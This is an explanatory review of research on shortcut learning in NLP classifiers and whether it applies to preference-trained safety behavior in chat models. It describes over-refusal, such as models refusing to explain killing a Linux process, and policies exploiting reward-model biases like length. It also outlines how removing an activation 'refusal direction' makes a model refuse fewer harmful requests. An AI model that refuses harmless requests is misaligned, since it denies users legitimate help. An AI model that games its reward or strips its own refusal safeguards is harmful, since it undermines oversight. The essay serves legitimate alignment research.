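# Do shortcut findings from NLP classifiers apply to preference-trained safety behavior in language models?

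## What was found about classifiers, and how are safety policies trained?

Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude refuse some requests, answer others with caution and help freely with the rest. Developers add this safety behavior after the main phase of training, largely by training the model on judgments about which responses people prefer. It is harder to tell what the model learns from those judgments. It may refuse to explain how to build a bomb because the answer would help someone do harm, or because the prompt contains the word "bomb". Both rules produce the same refusal on most prompts a developer would think to check.

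Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) ran into this problem some years earlier with text classifiers, programs that assign labels to text. Between 2018 and 2020, several groups showed that classifiers with high benchmark scores had often achieved them by relying on surface cues, such as a single word or the length of a sentence. Researchers found such shortcuts almost everywhere they looked. Safety training also fits a neural network to human judgments about text. Whether safety behavior is likely to be just as shallow depends on what produced the shortcuts in classifiers and how much of it is still present when developers train a model to behave safely.

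A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data because of a correlation there, but fails when the correlation breaks. In the bomb example, the harm that an answer would do is the target feature, the property that should decide the output. The word "bomb" is a spurious feature, which only occurs together with harm in the training data. Ordinary statistics cannot separate the two, since both predict the label. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) use causality to distinguish them in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, where a feature is spurious if changing it would not change the correct label. For example, replacing "bomb" with "explosive device" changes the wording but leaves the request just as dangerous.

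### Answering without the question

Much of the evidence comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The system receives a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the hypothesis an entailment if it must be true given the premise, a contradiction if it cannot be true, and neutral if it might be.

Crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, wrote all the hypotheses in the Stanford NLI dataset (SNLI). Each worker saw a premise, usually an image caption, and wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels, entailment, neutral, and contradiction. For example, one premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." Its entailed hypothesis is "There are at least three people on a loading dock." The neutral one is "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family," and the contradiction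 is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." The later MultiNLI dataset used the same procedure with premises from several genres.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a classifier on the hypotheses without the premises. The hypothesis alone should not be enough to do the task, because whether it contradicts the premise depends on both sentences. The classifier was a simple off-the-shelf program that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and word pairs. It still labeled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most frequent label. On the two MultiNLI test sets it reached 53.9% and 52.3%, against a baseline of about 35%.

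The explanation is how people write when they have to produce many such sentences quickly, and the bamboo example shows most of this. The worker wrote the entailment by replacing particulars with a vaguer count, the neutral sentence by adding a purpose that the premise leaves open, and the contradiction by adding "not". Gururangan and colleagues call such patterns annotation artifacts, meaning traces of how a dataset was written or labeled that reveal the label. They looked for these by computing how much more often each word occurs with each label than chance would predict. Negations such as "nobody" and "no" pointed to contradiction, and generic words such as "animal" and "outdoors" pointed to entailment. Length was also informative, because half of the SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more tokens (words or punctuation marks) were neutral.

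The instructions given to workers may have caused some of these artifacts. The worked example in the SNLI guidelines described two dogs running through a field as "animals outdoors". But no single cue was very common, and workers seem to have had many habits, which makes the artifacts hard to remove afterwards. For example, deleting every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word only in the other two classes, so it becomes a new artifact that predicts those classes instead.

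Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets with a stronger neural classifier. The table orders their results by dataset size. Accuracies are percentages on the test set, except for MultiNLI, which uses a development set.

| Dataset | Sentence pairs | Origin of the hypotheses | Hypothesis only | Most frequent label |
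|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 550,000 | Crowd workers | 69.0 | 34.3 |
| MultiNLI | 425,000 | Crowd workers | 55.5 | 35.5 |
| SPR | 150,000 | Automatic templates | 86.6 | 65.4 |
| FN+ | 150,000 | Automatic paraphrase | 61.1 | 57.5 |
| JOCI | 30,000 | Automatic generation | 62.6 | 57.3 |
| SciTail | 25,000 | School science questions and answers | 66.6 | 60.0 |
| SICK | 10,000 | Rewriting rules | 56.9 | 56.9 |
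| MPE | 10,000 | Simplified image captions | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| ADD-1 | 5,000 | One adjective added or removed | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| DPR | 3,400 | Pronoun replaced by a noun | 50.0 | 50.0 |

"Almost everywhere" is a little strong, since on four of the ten datasets the classifier only predicted the most frequent label. Those four are also the smallest, so the cues may be absent there, or there may be too few examples to learn them from. SPR's hypotheses were generated from templates, yet the hypothesis-only classifier beat the best published result (80.6%) for systems that read both sentences. Artifacts can therefore come from a rigid automatic procedure as well as from hurried crowd workers.

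A hypothesis-only score proves that a cue exists in the data, but not that a classifier with access to both sentences relies on it. Gururangan and colleagues therefore divided each test set into "easy" examples, which their premise-blind classifier had labeled correctly, and "hard" ones, which it had mislabeled, and ran three leading NLI systems on both parts. The best system scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. Despite this large drop, the system must be using more than those artifacts, because the premise-blind classifier scores zero on the hard part by construction. *HypoNLI* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) made a stricter split using telltale phrases; for example, 85.2% of the hypotheses that mention "video games" are contradictions. It found that pretrained models narrowed the gap between easy and hard examples, in the best case from 38 points to 23.

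### When the cue points the wrong way

A sharper test uses examples on which the suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) presents such a test for three heuristics about sentence structure. The lexical overlap heuristic is to assume that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its own words. This gives the right answer when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong answer when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge". The subsequence heuristic is to assume that a premise entails any unbroken stretch of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would wrongly entail "The actor danced". The constituent heuristic is to assume that a premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would wrongly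 entail "The artist slept".

McCoy and colleagues used templates to generate 10,000 sentence pairs for each heuristic, which gives the right answer on half of them and the wrong answer on the other half. They named the collection HANS. The strongest system they tried was BERT, a neural network that Google had pretrained on a large body of text. They trained it further on MultiNLI, and it scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test. It was nearly perfect on the HANS pairs where the heuristics are right. Where they are wrong, it scored 16% for lexical overlap, 4% for subsequences and 16% for constituents, while chance is 50%. Scores that far below chance are hard to explain as confusion, but consistent use of the wrong rule would produce them. Crowd workers also found the pairs difficult and got 76% right, but their errors fell evenly on both labels.

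The training data explain much of this. MultiNLI's training set contains 2,158 examples that support the lexical overlap heuristic and 261 that contradict it, so the heuristic is right 89% of the time it applies. Of the 261 exceptions, 133 have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, and a second shortcut ("a negation on one side means contradiction") accounts for those. That leaves 128 examples out of roughly 393,000 as evidence against the heuristic. This is a case of underspecification, in which several rules fit the training data equally well, or here almost equally well, but give different answers on other data.

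McCoy and colleagues thought BERT was probably capable of doing better on HANS. It got 0% of the pairs in which subject and object swap places, but other work had found that it handled subject-verb agreement, which requires telling a subject from an object. Little in MultiNLI had required it to use that ability. When they added 30,000 HANS-type sentence pairs to the training set, about 8% of its original size, BERT's score on HANS rose to nearly 100%. The improvement did not always extend to sentence types missing from the added data. In one trial, the added pairs with passive premises all had the answer "not entailed", and BERT then failed every passive pair with the opposite answer, probably because it had replaced one shortcut with another.

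Kaushik and colleagues used edited movie reviews to test sentiment classifiers, which label reviews as positive or negative. They asked crowd workers to reverse the verdict of IMDb reviews while keeping the text coherent and making only the necessary changes. For example, a worker might change "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10" and leave the plot summary as it was. They then trained classifiers on 1,707 original reviews and tested them on both original and edited ones. The accuracy of a linear classifier based on word counts fell from 80.0% on the originals to 51.0% on the edited versions, about what guessing would achieve. A recurrent neural network trained from scratch fell from 79.3% to 55.7%, while BERT fell only from 87.4% to 82.2%.

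The linear classifier had treated words such as "romantic" as signs of a good review and words such as "horror" as signs of a bad one. Editors reversed each review's verdict but left these words alone, because a film's genre has no bearing on whether the reviewer liked it. In the edited reviews, such words therefore indicate the wrong verdict more often than the right one, which makes these reviews a harsher test than they may seem. The same problem occurs in reverse, as a linear classifier trained on the edited reviews scored 91.2% on edited text and 58.3% on originals. Both sets contain such cues, but they cancel out when the sets are combined, and a classifier trained on both scored 83.7% and 87.3% on the two sets.

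BERT lost much more accuracy on NLI than on reviews. After training on 1,670 original SNLI pairs, it scored 72.2% on the ordinary test and 39.7% on pairs whose premises crowd workers had rewritten to change the answer. Training on the full 500,000 pairs raised these scores to 90.4% and 54.3%, but the gap between them grew slightly, from 32.5 to 36.1 points. More data of the same kind improved the classifier without making it less dependent on the cues.

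These results come from different tasks and systems, but the experiments had much in common. The classifiers chose from two or three labels, so one cue could determine the entire output. They were trained to minimize one loss, essentially a penalty for giving the correct label a low probability, on examples collected beforehand, and their outputs during training did not affect which examples they saw next. In SNLI and MultiNLI, crowd workers wrote half of every example, the hypothesis, to fit a requested label. The original IMDb reviews, however, came from ordinary reviewers, and SPR's hypotheses came from templates. The high scores all came from test sets with the same source as the training data, in which the same cues predicted the same labels, so relying on a shortcut did not lower a model's score. McCoy and colleagues concluded that such test sets may be inadequate for determining whether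 a model has learned the intended task.

### How developers train a safety policy

Unlike a classifier, a safety-trained language model responds to a prompt x with text y, which may be several pages long. Researchers describe the model as a policy, written π(y|x), which is a probability distribution over all possible responses to each prompt. Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard way to train one.

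The first stage is pretraining, in which a neural network is trained on an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, to predict each token from the ones before it. The result is a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Asked for the capital of France, it may respond with a question about the capital of Germany, since lists of questions are common on the web.

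Supervised fine-tuning comes next. Developers collect prompts paired with good responses and continue training with the same next-token loss, computed only on the response tokens. The model then answers questions, and if the collection includes polite refusals of dangerous requests, the model also begins to refuse them.

The well-known "superficial alignment hypothesis" is easily mistaken for the inference from classifiers. It holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use. Lambert considers the hypothesis wrong, pointing out that reinforcement learning after pretraining can raise a model's scores on hard reasoning tests. Whether or not it is right, the hypothesis doesn't settle whether safety training teaches shortcuts, because it concerns how much later training adds, not which feature of a prompt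 triggers which behavior. A few thousand examples might teach a model to refuse exactly the harmful requests, while a few million might teach it to refuse anything that contains an alarming word.

Demonstrations are expensive to write, and for many prompts people find it easier to recognize a better answer than to compose one. The next stage therefore uses comparisons. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better, y⁺, over the worse, y⁻. Training on judgments of this sort is preference training. In its classic form it goes through a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, r(x, y). Developers usually make it from the fine-tuned language model by adding a small output layer. It rests on a simple assumption about choice, the Bradley–Terry model, on which the probability that a person prefers y⁺ to y⁻ depends only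 on the difference between their scores. The loss for one comparison is

−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. If the reward model scores both responses equally, it gives the annotator's choice a probability of one half, and the loss is 0.69. If it puts the preferred response two points ahead, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. With the order reversed the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the reward model until differences in score match the recorded choices as well as they can.

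The loss contains no term for the annotator's reasons. One annotator may prefer a refusal because compliance would have been dangerous, and another because the refusal was courteous and well organized, but the recorded preference is the same. The reward model has to learn from many comparisons what the preferred responses have in common.

Its scores then train the policy by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and shifts toward what earns reward. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores each complete response, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Then the cycle repeats with fresh responses from the changed policy. Across all prompts, the aim is to find the policy π that maximizes

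E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(y|x) ‖ π₀(y|x) )

The left-hand term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The right-hand term penalizes the policy for drifting from a reference policy π₀, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero if the two policies behave identically and large if the new one often gives responses that the old one would almost never have given. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. Some penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy optimized too hard against it will exploit its errors, such as a bias toward long answers.

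InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that made this recipe standard, used about 10,000 demonstrations, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning, according to Lambert. Later recipes use more data and have more stages. Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, used roughly a million demonstrations and a million preference pairs. By 2026 several open models, including DeepSeek V4, ended training with a step in which a single student model learns from more than ten specialist teacher models. The leading companies do not publish their full recipes, so the scheme above is best read as the basis from which their methods developed.

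Two variations matter for safety training. The first, direct preference optimization (DPO), needs no separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution: the best policy takes the probability of each response under π₀, multiplies it by exp(r(x, y)/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that expression for the reward gives β times the logarithm of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The prompt term cancels when the preference loss subtracts one response's reward from the other's. The loss then contains no separate reward model, so the developer can train the policy directly on the recorded comparisons. This makes DPO closer to training a classifier, with one loss over a fixed set of examples.

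The other variation changes who does the judging. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced for its Claude models, people write a list of principles. A language model uses them to revise draft responses. It also chooses between pairs of responses according to a principle, and those choices become the comparisons for preference training. Grading by rubric is more specific. Each prompt has a written list of criteria, often weighted, and a language model checks a response against them to produce the reward. Lambert's example is a request for museum exhibits, with criteria such as whether the response names exactly five artifacts. The format would work equally well for a dangerous request, with criteria for what the response must leave out and what help it should still offer. Rubrics put some of the reasons for a preference into writing, though a model still has to apply them.

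### Two places for a shortcut

Safety training involves a prompt and a scored response, so it allows two kinds of error that are easy to confuse.

A prompt shortcut is a surface cue in the prompt that the policy uses to decide how to respond. Lambert gives an example that became notorious in 2023, when some chat models refused to explain how to "kill" (stop) a running Linux process, in one case with a lecture about harming "any other living being". This is over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. Lambert warns against blaming the training method alone, since the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) and the developer's choice of data also affected such cases. Prompt shortcuts can also cause the opposite error, because a policy that refuses on account of certain words may answer a harmful request that avoids them.

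A reward shortcut is a surface property of responses that the reward model scores too highly. Length is the standard example. If annotators tend to prefer thorough answers, and thorough answers tend to be long, a reward model that scores longer answers higher will match most of their choices, and the policy trained with it will become wordy whatever the prompt. In safety training, the property might be an apologetic tone or a closing warning, if those were common in the responses annotators preferred.

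An NLI classifier can have only the counterpart of a prompt shortcut, because its input may contain a misleading cue but its output is a bare label, such as "contradiction", with no length or tone to overvalue. The training loss compares that label directly with the correct one, without a learned judge in between. The reward model is quite similar to an NLI classifier, since it takes a pair of texts as input, learns from fixed human judgments, and minimizes one loss. If it scores by length, it has an ordinary classifier shortcut, which becomes a different kind of error when a second model is trained to maximize the score. The two kinds of error can also combine, since a reward model that favors any refusal of a prompt containing the word "kill" will train a prompt shortcut into the policy.

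Four differences have been proposed between safety training and the classifier experiments. A chat model is pretrained on a far wider range of text than any of those classifiers saw. It is trained to behave a certain way in open-ended conversation, while the classifiers chose among two or three labels. In the standard recipe, the chat model learns from human judgments indirectly, through a reward model. The prompts and responses in safety training are also more varied than the image captions and film reviews used to train the classifiers.

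## Does broad pretraining stop a model from relying on shortcuts?

Kaushik and colleagues trained their linear sentiment classifier only on a small set of film reviews, which contained little evidence that "horror" names a genre while "boring" expresses an opinion. A chat model is first trained to predict the next token across a large part of the web. This takes some grasp of what sentences mean, because the way a story or a manual continues depends on the meaning of what came before. By the end of pretraining, the model's internal representations (the lists of numbers, or activations, that each layer computes from the text) carry information about topics, intentions and consequences, and about the personas of the people who write. Safety training would then only have to connect an existing representation of harm to refusal. On this argument, the model doesn't need to rely on the word "bomb",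 because it can use that representation instead.

BERT complicates the argument that broad pretraining stops a model from relying on shortcuts. It was also pretrained, and it coped well with the edited film reviews, but it still followed the misleading heuristics on HANS. Chat models have seen far more text than BERT, but this is a difference of degree, so the argument depends on whether additional pretraining reduces reliance on shortcuts, and under what conditions.

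### Learning from exceptions

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, measured how much accuracy models lose when the test text is out-of-distribution, meaning it comes from a different kind of source than the training text. For example, they trained sentiment classifiers on short reviews by professional critics and tested them on long reviews by ordinary viewers. When rating how similar two sentences are, an LSTM (an older kind of recurrent network) lost over 35% of its performance on unfamiliar sources, while RoBERTa, a version of BERT pretrained on about ten times as much text, did slightly better on unfamiliar sources than on familiar ones. A BERT model trained on the telephone transcripts in MultiNLI scored 81.4% on telephone transcripts, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations.

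Larger versions of BERT did not have a smaller performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar text. More varied pretraining data seemed to help, since RoBERTa was more robust than the large version of BERT and the amount of data was one of the main differences between them. Hendrycks and colleagues considered this only a partial explanation. Models built on GloVe, an older set of word vectors, were less robust than BERT, even though GloVe was trained on roughly 840 billion tokens and BERT on about 3 billion.

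These tests changed the topic and style of the text, which doesn't necessarily break a shortcut. Crowd workers wrote the MultiNLI hypotheses by the same procedure in every genre, so negation probably predicts contradiction in the letters as well as in the telephone transcripts. A model that relied on negation could therefore pass this test easily.

In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) used two tests on which the shortcut fails, HANS and PAWS. PAWS is a paraphrase detection test whose sentence pairs share most of their words but often differ in meaning, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" They trained the paraphrase models on QQP, a collection of question pairs from the website Quora in which those with the same words are nearly always paraphrases.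 The table gives accuracies in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Pretraining text | MultiNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, random start | None | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT-base | 16 GB | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large | 16 GB | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 160 GB | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 160 GB | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

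Pretraining raises accuracy on HANS from chance to 77%, but it barely helps on PAWS, where every model scores below chance. If pretraining had simply taught the models to understand sentences, and they had applied that understanding, it should have helped on both.

Tu and colleagues suspected that the gains on HANS came from exceptions in the training data. MultiNLI contains 727 pairs in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise but the label is "not entailed". (McCoy and colleagues had counted 261, presumably by a stricter criterion.) Tu and colleagues ranked the non-entailed training pairs by word overlap and removed them starting with the highest. After they removed 6.4% of the training data, most of the pretrained models scored close to chance on HANS, no better than models without pretraining. Removing the same number of pairs at random had no such effect. They had removed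 far more than the 727 pairs with full overlap, so the models must also have been learning from pairs with partial overlap.

The same explanation accounts for several other results. BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI stopped improving after about three passes through the training data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth, because the rare exceptions take longer to learn. This is probably why Tu and colleagues' BERT scored 62.5% on HANS, while McCoy and colleagues' scored 53.8%. PAWS is harder because its sentences are longer and more complex, and QQP has only 247 exceptions of the relevant kind. Even after training directly on about 12,000 PAWS pairs, Tu and colleagues' models had difficulty reaching 90%, but they quickly reached 100% on HANS with the same number of HANS pairs. Training on several related datasets at once raised BERT's PAWS score from 36.1% to 45.9%, but the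 score fell back to 38.2% when Tu and colleagues deleted 228 exceptions from QQP.

Pretraining therefore makes shortcuts less likely if the training data contain cases where the shortcut fails. A pretrained model needs fewer such cases than a model trained from scratch, though the number depends on how subtle they are. For safety training, these cases would be harmless prompts with alarming words and harmful prompts without them. If developers supply neither, these results give little reason to expect pretraining to make up for their absence.

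### Which feature a modern model picks

The largest model in those experiments had a few hundred million parameters, and a current language model might learn the sensible rule even without exceptions in its training data. Researchers tested this in 2026 with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. They fine-tuned it to sort passages into two categories, X and Y, where every X passage was code with Spanish text and every Y passage was English prose. The model could therefore fit the training data equally well by separating code from prose or Spanish from English. When tested on Spanish prose and English code, it sorted by language.

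They then ran the same contest between many other features, 37 in all, including tone, topic, planted strings of characters and whether the passage is truthful. This gave 663 usable pairs, each trained with the correlation running both ways. The results fit a simple pattern, in which each feature has a single number, its strength, and the margin by which the model favors feature A over feature B is approximately

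s(A) − s(B)

The margin is in log-odds, so the formula has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, with features in place of responses. When the researchers estimated the strengths from all pairs but one, they predicted the winner of the remaining pair 92.4% of the time.

Language and "leetspeak", in which digits replace some letters, were among the strongest features. Lying, sycophancy and harmfulness were among the weakest. A passage counted as harmful if following its advice would hurt someone, which is close to the target feature in safety training. When the researchers taught the model to refuse on one class of passages and comply on the other, its refusals mostly followed whichever feature it had favored when labeling passages.

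Some results are more encouraging. With Qwen3.6-27B, a model about sixteen times larger, all the safety-related features gained strength in fine-tuning, and harmfulness gained the most. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually moved the fine-tuned model toward it. Exceptions also helped, and their absolute number mattered more than their share of the data. One variant added a third combination to the training data, such as English code labeled as code. The model then handled the fourth combination correctly in 69% of the pairs, although most of the failures involved safety-related features such as lying.

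The experiments are preliminary. An AI system wrote and ran most of the code, and the researcher responsible gave the overall story around an 80% chance of being right. Nothing in the training data favored code over language, so the model was not making a mistake in the usual sense. Real safety data are never so perfectly confounded. Still, the experiments are direct evidence against the idea that a model with a good representation of harm will rely on it by default.

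Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, offer an explanation for why a model might rely on the wrong feature. They distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily the network can extract it from the input). They built artificial datasets with two features and amplified one feature's signal to make it more available. In one setting, the target feature predicted the label 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut's signal was 64 times as large. The networks relied on the shortcut far more than its predictivity justified. Linear models showed little of this bias, a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it, and deeper networks had more of it.

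Pretraining changes how available a feature is to a model. The relevant measure is extractability, meaning how easily a simple classifier can read the feature from the model's representations. Pretraining makes language, tone and format easy to extract, so a model may still rely on them even if pretraining also makes meaning easy to extract, as its proponents assume.

In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) fitted a linear classifier to the frozen representations of a BERT model that had not been trained on the NLI dataset MultiNLI. They tested how well it could predict the target, which was the relation between the two sentences, and a shortcut, which was the presence of a negation in the hypothesis. They grouped the examples by label and negation, and reported accuracy on the group where the classifier did worst. This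 worst-group accuracy was 37.4% for the target (chance is 33%) and 69.9% for the shortcut (chance is 50%), so the shortcut was considerably easier to extract. For DeBERTa-large, a stronger pretrained model, the figures were 61.8% and 66.4%. Better pretraining had made the target much easier to extract and the shortcut slightly harder.

After fine-tuning on MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy was 26.0% for a randomly initialized BERT, 66.1% for the ordinary pretrained BERT and 81.2% for DeBERTa-large, although all three were trained on the same exceptions to the shortcut. This fits Tu and colleagues' account and suggests that today's much larger models should need even fewer exceptions, at least for features that pretraining has made easy to extract.

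### Do generative classifiers resist shortcuts?

Other research examines whether the form of the training objective protects against shortcuts. An ordinary classifier is discriminative, meaning that it learns p(y|x), the probability of a label y given a text x. A generative classifier learns p(x|y), the probability of the text given the label. To decide whether a comment is toxic, it computes the probability of the comment's text under each label, toxic and harmless, multiplies each probability by how common that label is, and picks the label with the larger result.

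Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, argue that a generative objective makes a classifier less likely to rely on shortcuts. Once a cue gives a discriminative classifier the right answer on most examples, the loss on those examples is close to zero, and training does little more to teach it the target feature. A generative classifier has to account for every word of the text, so learning the cue alone is not enough. They compared the two kinds of classifier on five benchmarks, training every model from scratch, and the generative classifier had the best accuracy on the hard cases in all five.

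Only one of the five benchmarks, CivilComments, consists of text. It contains online comments labeled as toxic or not, and mentions of groups such as Muslims or women are more common in the toxic ones. The generative classifier had a worst-group accuracy of 61.4%, compared with 53.3% for a standard discriminative classifier, but its overall accuracy was lower, at 79.8% compared with 90.6%. Since only about one in nine comments is toxic, part of the worst-group gain may come from labeling more comments toxic rather than from relying less on the names of groups.

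Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, found the opposite. In a controlled test on artificial data, a generative classifier relied more on the shortcut than a discriminative one of almost equal size. They then rewrote film reviews so that most of the positive ones were in Gen Z slang and most of the negative ones in mock-Shakespearean English. When 90% of the training reviews fit this pattern, the worst-group accuracy of a generative classifier based on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, was close to zero, while BERT's was about 27%. They explain the result from the same fact Li and colleagues start from, that a generative classifier has to model everything that goes with a label. When a writing style goes with the label, the classifier learns the style too, and so gives a positive review in Shakespearean English a low probability under the positive label.

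Kasa and colleagues also ran models of several sizes on CivilComments. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent. The first three columns are for models trained from scratch.

| Classifier | 3.3M parameters | 30.3M | 120.4M | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, discriminative | 38.1 | 43.3 | 42.2 | 44.8 |
| GPT-2, scores the comment under each label | 0.0 | 27.1 | 36.7 | 32.8 |
| GPT-2, predicts the label after the comment | 3.8 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 40.6 |

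Pretraining barely helps here. It raises BERT's score by less than three points over the largest model trained from scratch, and both GPT-2 versions do worse with it. Each figure comes from a single random seed, so small differences mean little, but no gain in the table is close to the 40 points that Izmailov and colleagues found on MultiNLI.

The two papers do not flatly contradict each other. On artificial data, Li and colleagues found that either kind of classifier can perform better, depending on the strength of the spurious correlation and the amount of irrelevant noise in the input, so neither objective is a general safeguard against shortcuts.

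The dispute has limited relevance to chat models because pretraining is generative and the later stages mostly are not. Supervised fine-tuning computes its loss only on the response, so it teaches the discriminative p(y|x), with a long y, and does not require the model to account for the whole prompt. If generative training has benefits, they reach a safety policy through its pretrained representations, but whether the policy refuses can still depend on a single word.

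### Having the right feature without using it

A network can learn the right feature and still base its decisions on the wrong one. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) provides the clearest evidence, from image classifiers. The classifiers had to tell waterbirds from landbirds in a dataset called Waterbirds, where 95% of the training photographs show the bird against the matching background. A classifier trained on these photographs relied partly on the background, and scored 73.8% on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. When every training photograph had a matching background, that figure was 38.4%. But when Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds in the test photographs with plain gray, both classifiers scored about 94%. They had learned to recognize the birds almost as well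 as a classifier trained without misleading backgrounds, but what they had learned had too little influence on their predictions whenever a background was present.

The remedy is last-layer retraining. In this kind of classifier, many layers turn the image into a list of features, and the last layer computes a weighted sum of those features for each label. Kirichenko and colleagues froze all the earlier layers and retrained the last one on a small set of images in which background and bird were unrelated. New weights could not have recovered the information about the bird if the earlier layers had discarded it. In Izmailov and colleagues' later runs, the method raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 68.9% to 91.1%.

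Most of that knowledge came from pretraining. Izmailov and colleagues applied the same procedure to a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, without training its earlier layers on Waterbirds, and the network reached 88.2%.

Text classifiers show the same effect. Retraining BERT's last layer raised its worst-group accuracy from 67.5% to 72.6% on MultiNLI and from 61.0% to 78.8% on CivilComments. The smaller gain on MultiNLI suggests that BERT represented the relation between the sentences imperfectly, so better last-layer weights could recover only part of the lost accuracy.

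Retraining the final layer requires examples in which the cue and the label are unrelated, so someone must already know the cue. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to medical data and found that the retrained classifiers remained susceptible to spurious correlations. Even when a new final layer reads a feature successfully, this proves only that the information is present, not that the original network used it.

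### Judging a request harmless and refusing it

Safety-trained models have a similar gap between what they represent and what they do. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for it in the activations of several open chat models. They collected harmful and harmless instructions, some of which the model handled correctly and some incorrectly. They then compared the activations at two points in the input, the last token of the user's instruction and the last token before the response begins, which comes after the formatting tokens that mark the end of the user's turn.

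At the earlier point, the activations grouped by whether the instruction was harmful, and at the later point by whether the model was about to refuse it. The two groupings differed when the model mishandled an instruction. For example, a harmless instruction that the model went on to refuse could be grouped with the harmless ones at the earlier point and with the refused ones at the later point. In such a case, the model refused even though its earlier activations contained the information needed for the right decision.

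*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (March 2026) reports a compatible result. In a two-dimensional projection of one model's activations, the harmless requests the model refused lay among the requests it answered. If the model had represented these requests by their alarming words alone, they would probably have been closer to the harmful ones.

Clusters only establish a correlation. An activation pattern that accompanies refusal might be a by-product of something else, such as the length of the prompt. Steering is a way to test whether it has an effect. The researcher averages the activations over two sets of prompts, for example refused and accepted ones, and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a direction r in the space of activations. While the model processes a new prompt, the researcher replaces the activation h with

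h + αr

where α sets the size of the push. Alternatively, the researcher removes whatever part of h lies along r. The prompt and the model's weights stay the same, so any change in the response must come from the intervention. For example, in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, removing a single refusal direction lowered the share of harmful requests that the model refused from 68% to 20%. Steering does not prove that r means what its label suggests, however, because the two sets of prompts may differ in several ways at once.

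Zhao and colleagues faced this problem because steering the model along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes it refuse a harmless instruction. To separate the two, they appended a question asking whether the instruction could cause harm and had the model answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless instruction, the model normally answers "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", as if the model now classified the instruction as harmful. Steering along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

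The first half of this result is stronger, because a direction that merely triggered refusals probably wouldn't make a model say "Certainly". The second half is ambiguous, because "No" is both the correct answer and a natural way to begin a refusal. In an online discussion of the work, the researchers accepted that the refusal direction may do little more than make the model produce words of refusal. Refusal would then be shallower than the judgment of harm, which is also how the researchers interpret it.

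Two further findings support the separation. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, the models complied, but their internal representation of harmfulness barely changed. A simple classifier using this representation also detected unsafe prompts about as well as or better than Llama Guard 3 8B, which Meta trained for that purpose.

These results fit the idea that pretraining teaches a model to recognize harm, and that safety training then connects this recognition imperfectly to refusal. They do not show where the recognition comes from, because Zhao and colleagues studied chat models that had already been through safety training, not base models. They also do not show why a model refuses a request it represents as harmless. A prompt shortcut is the obvious candidate, but testing for one would require changing a request's wording while keeping its meaning.

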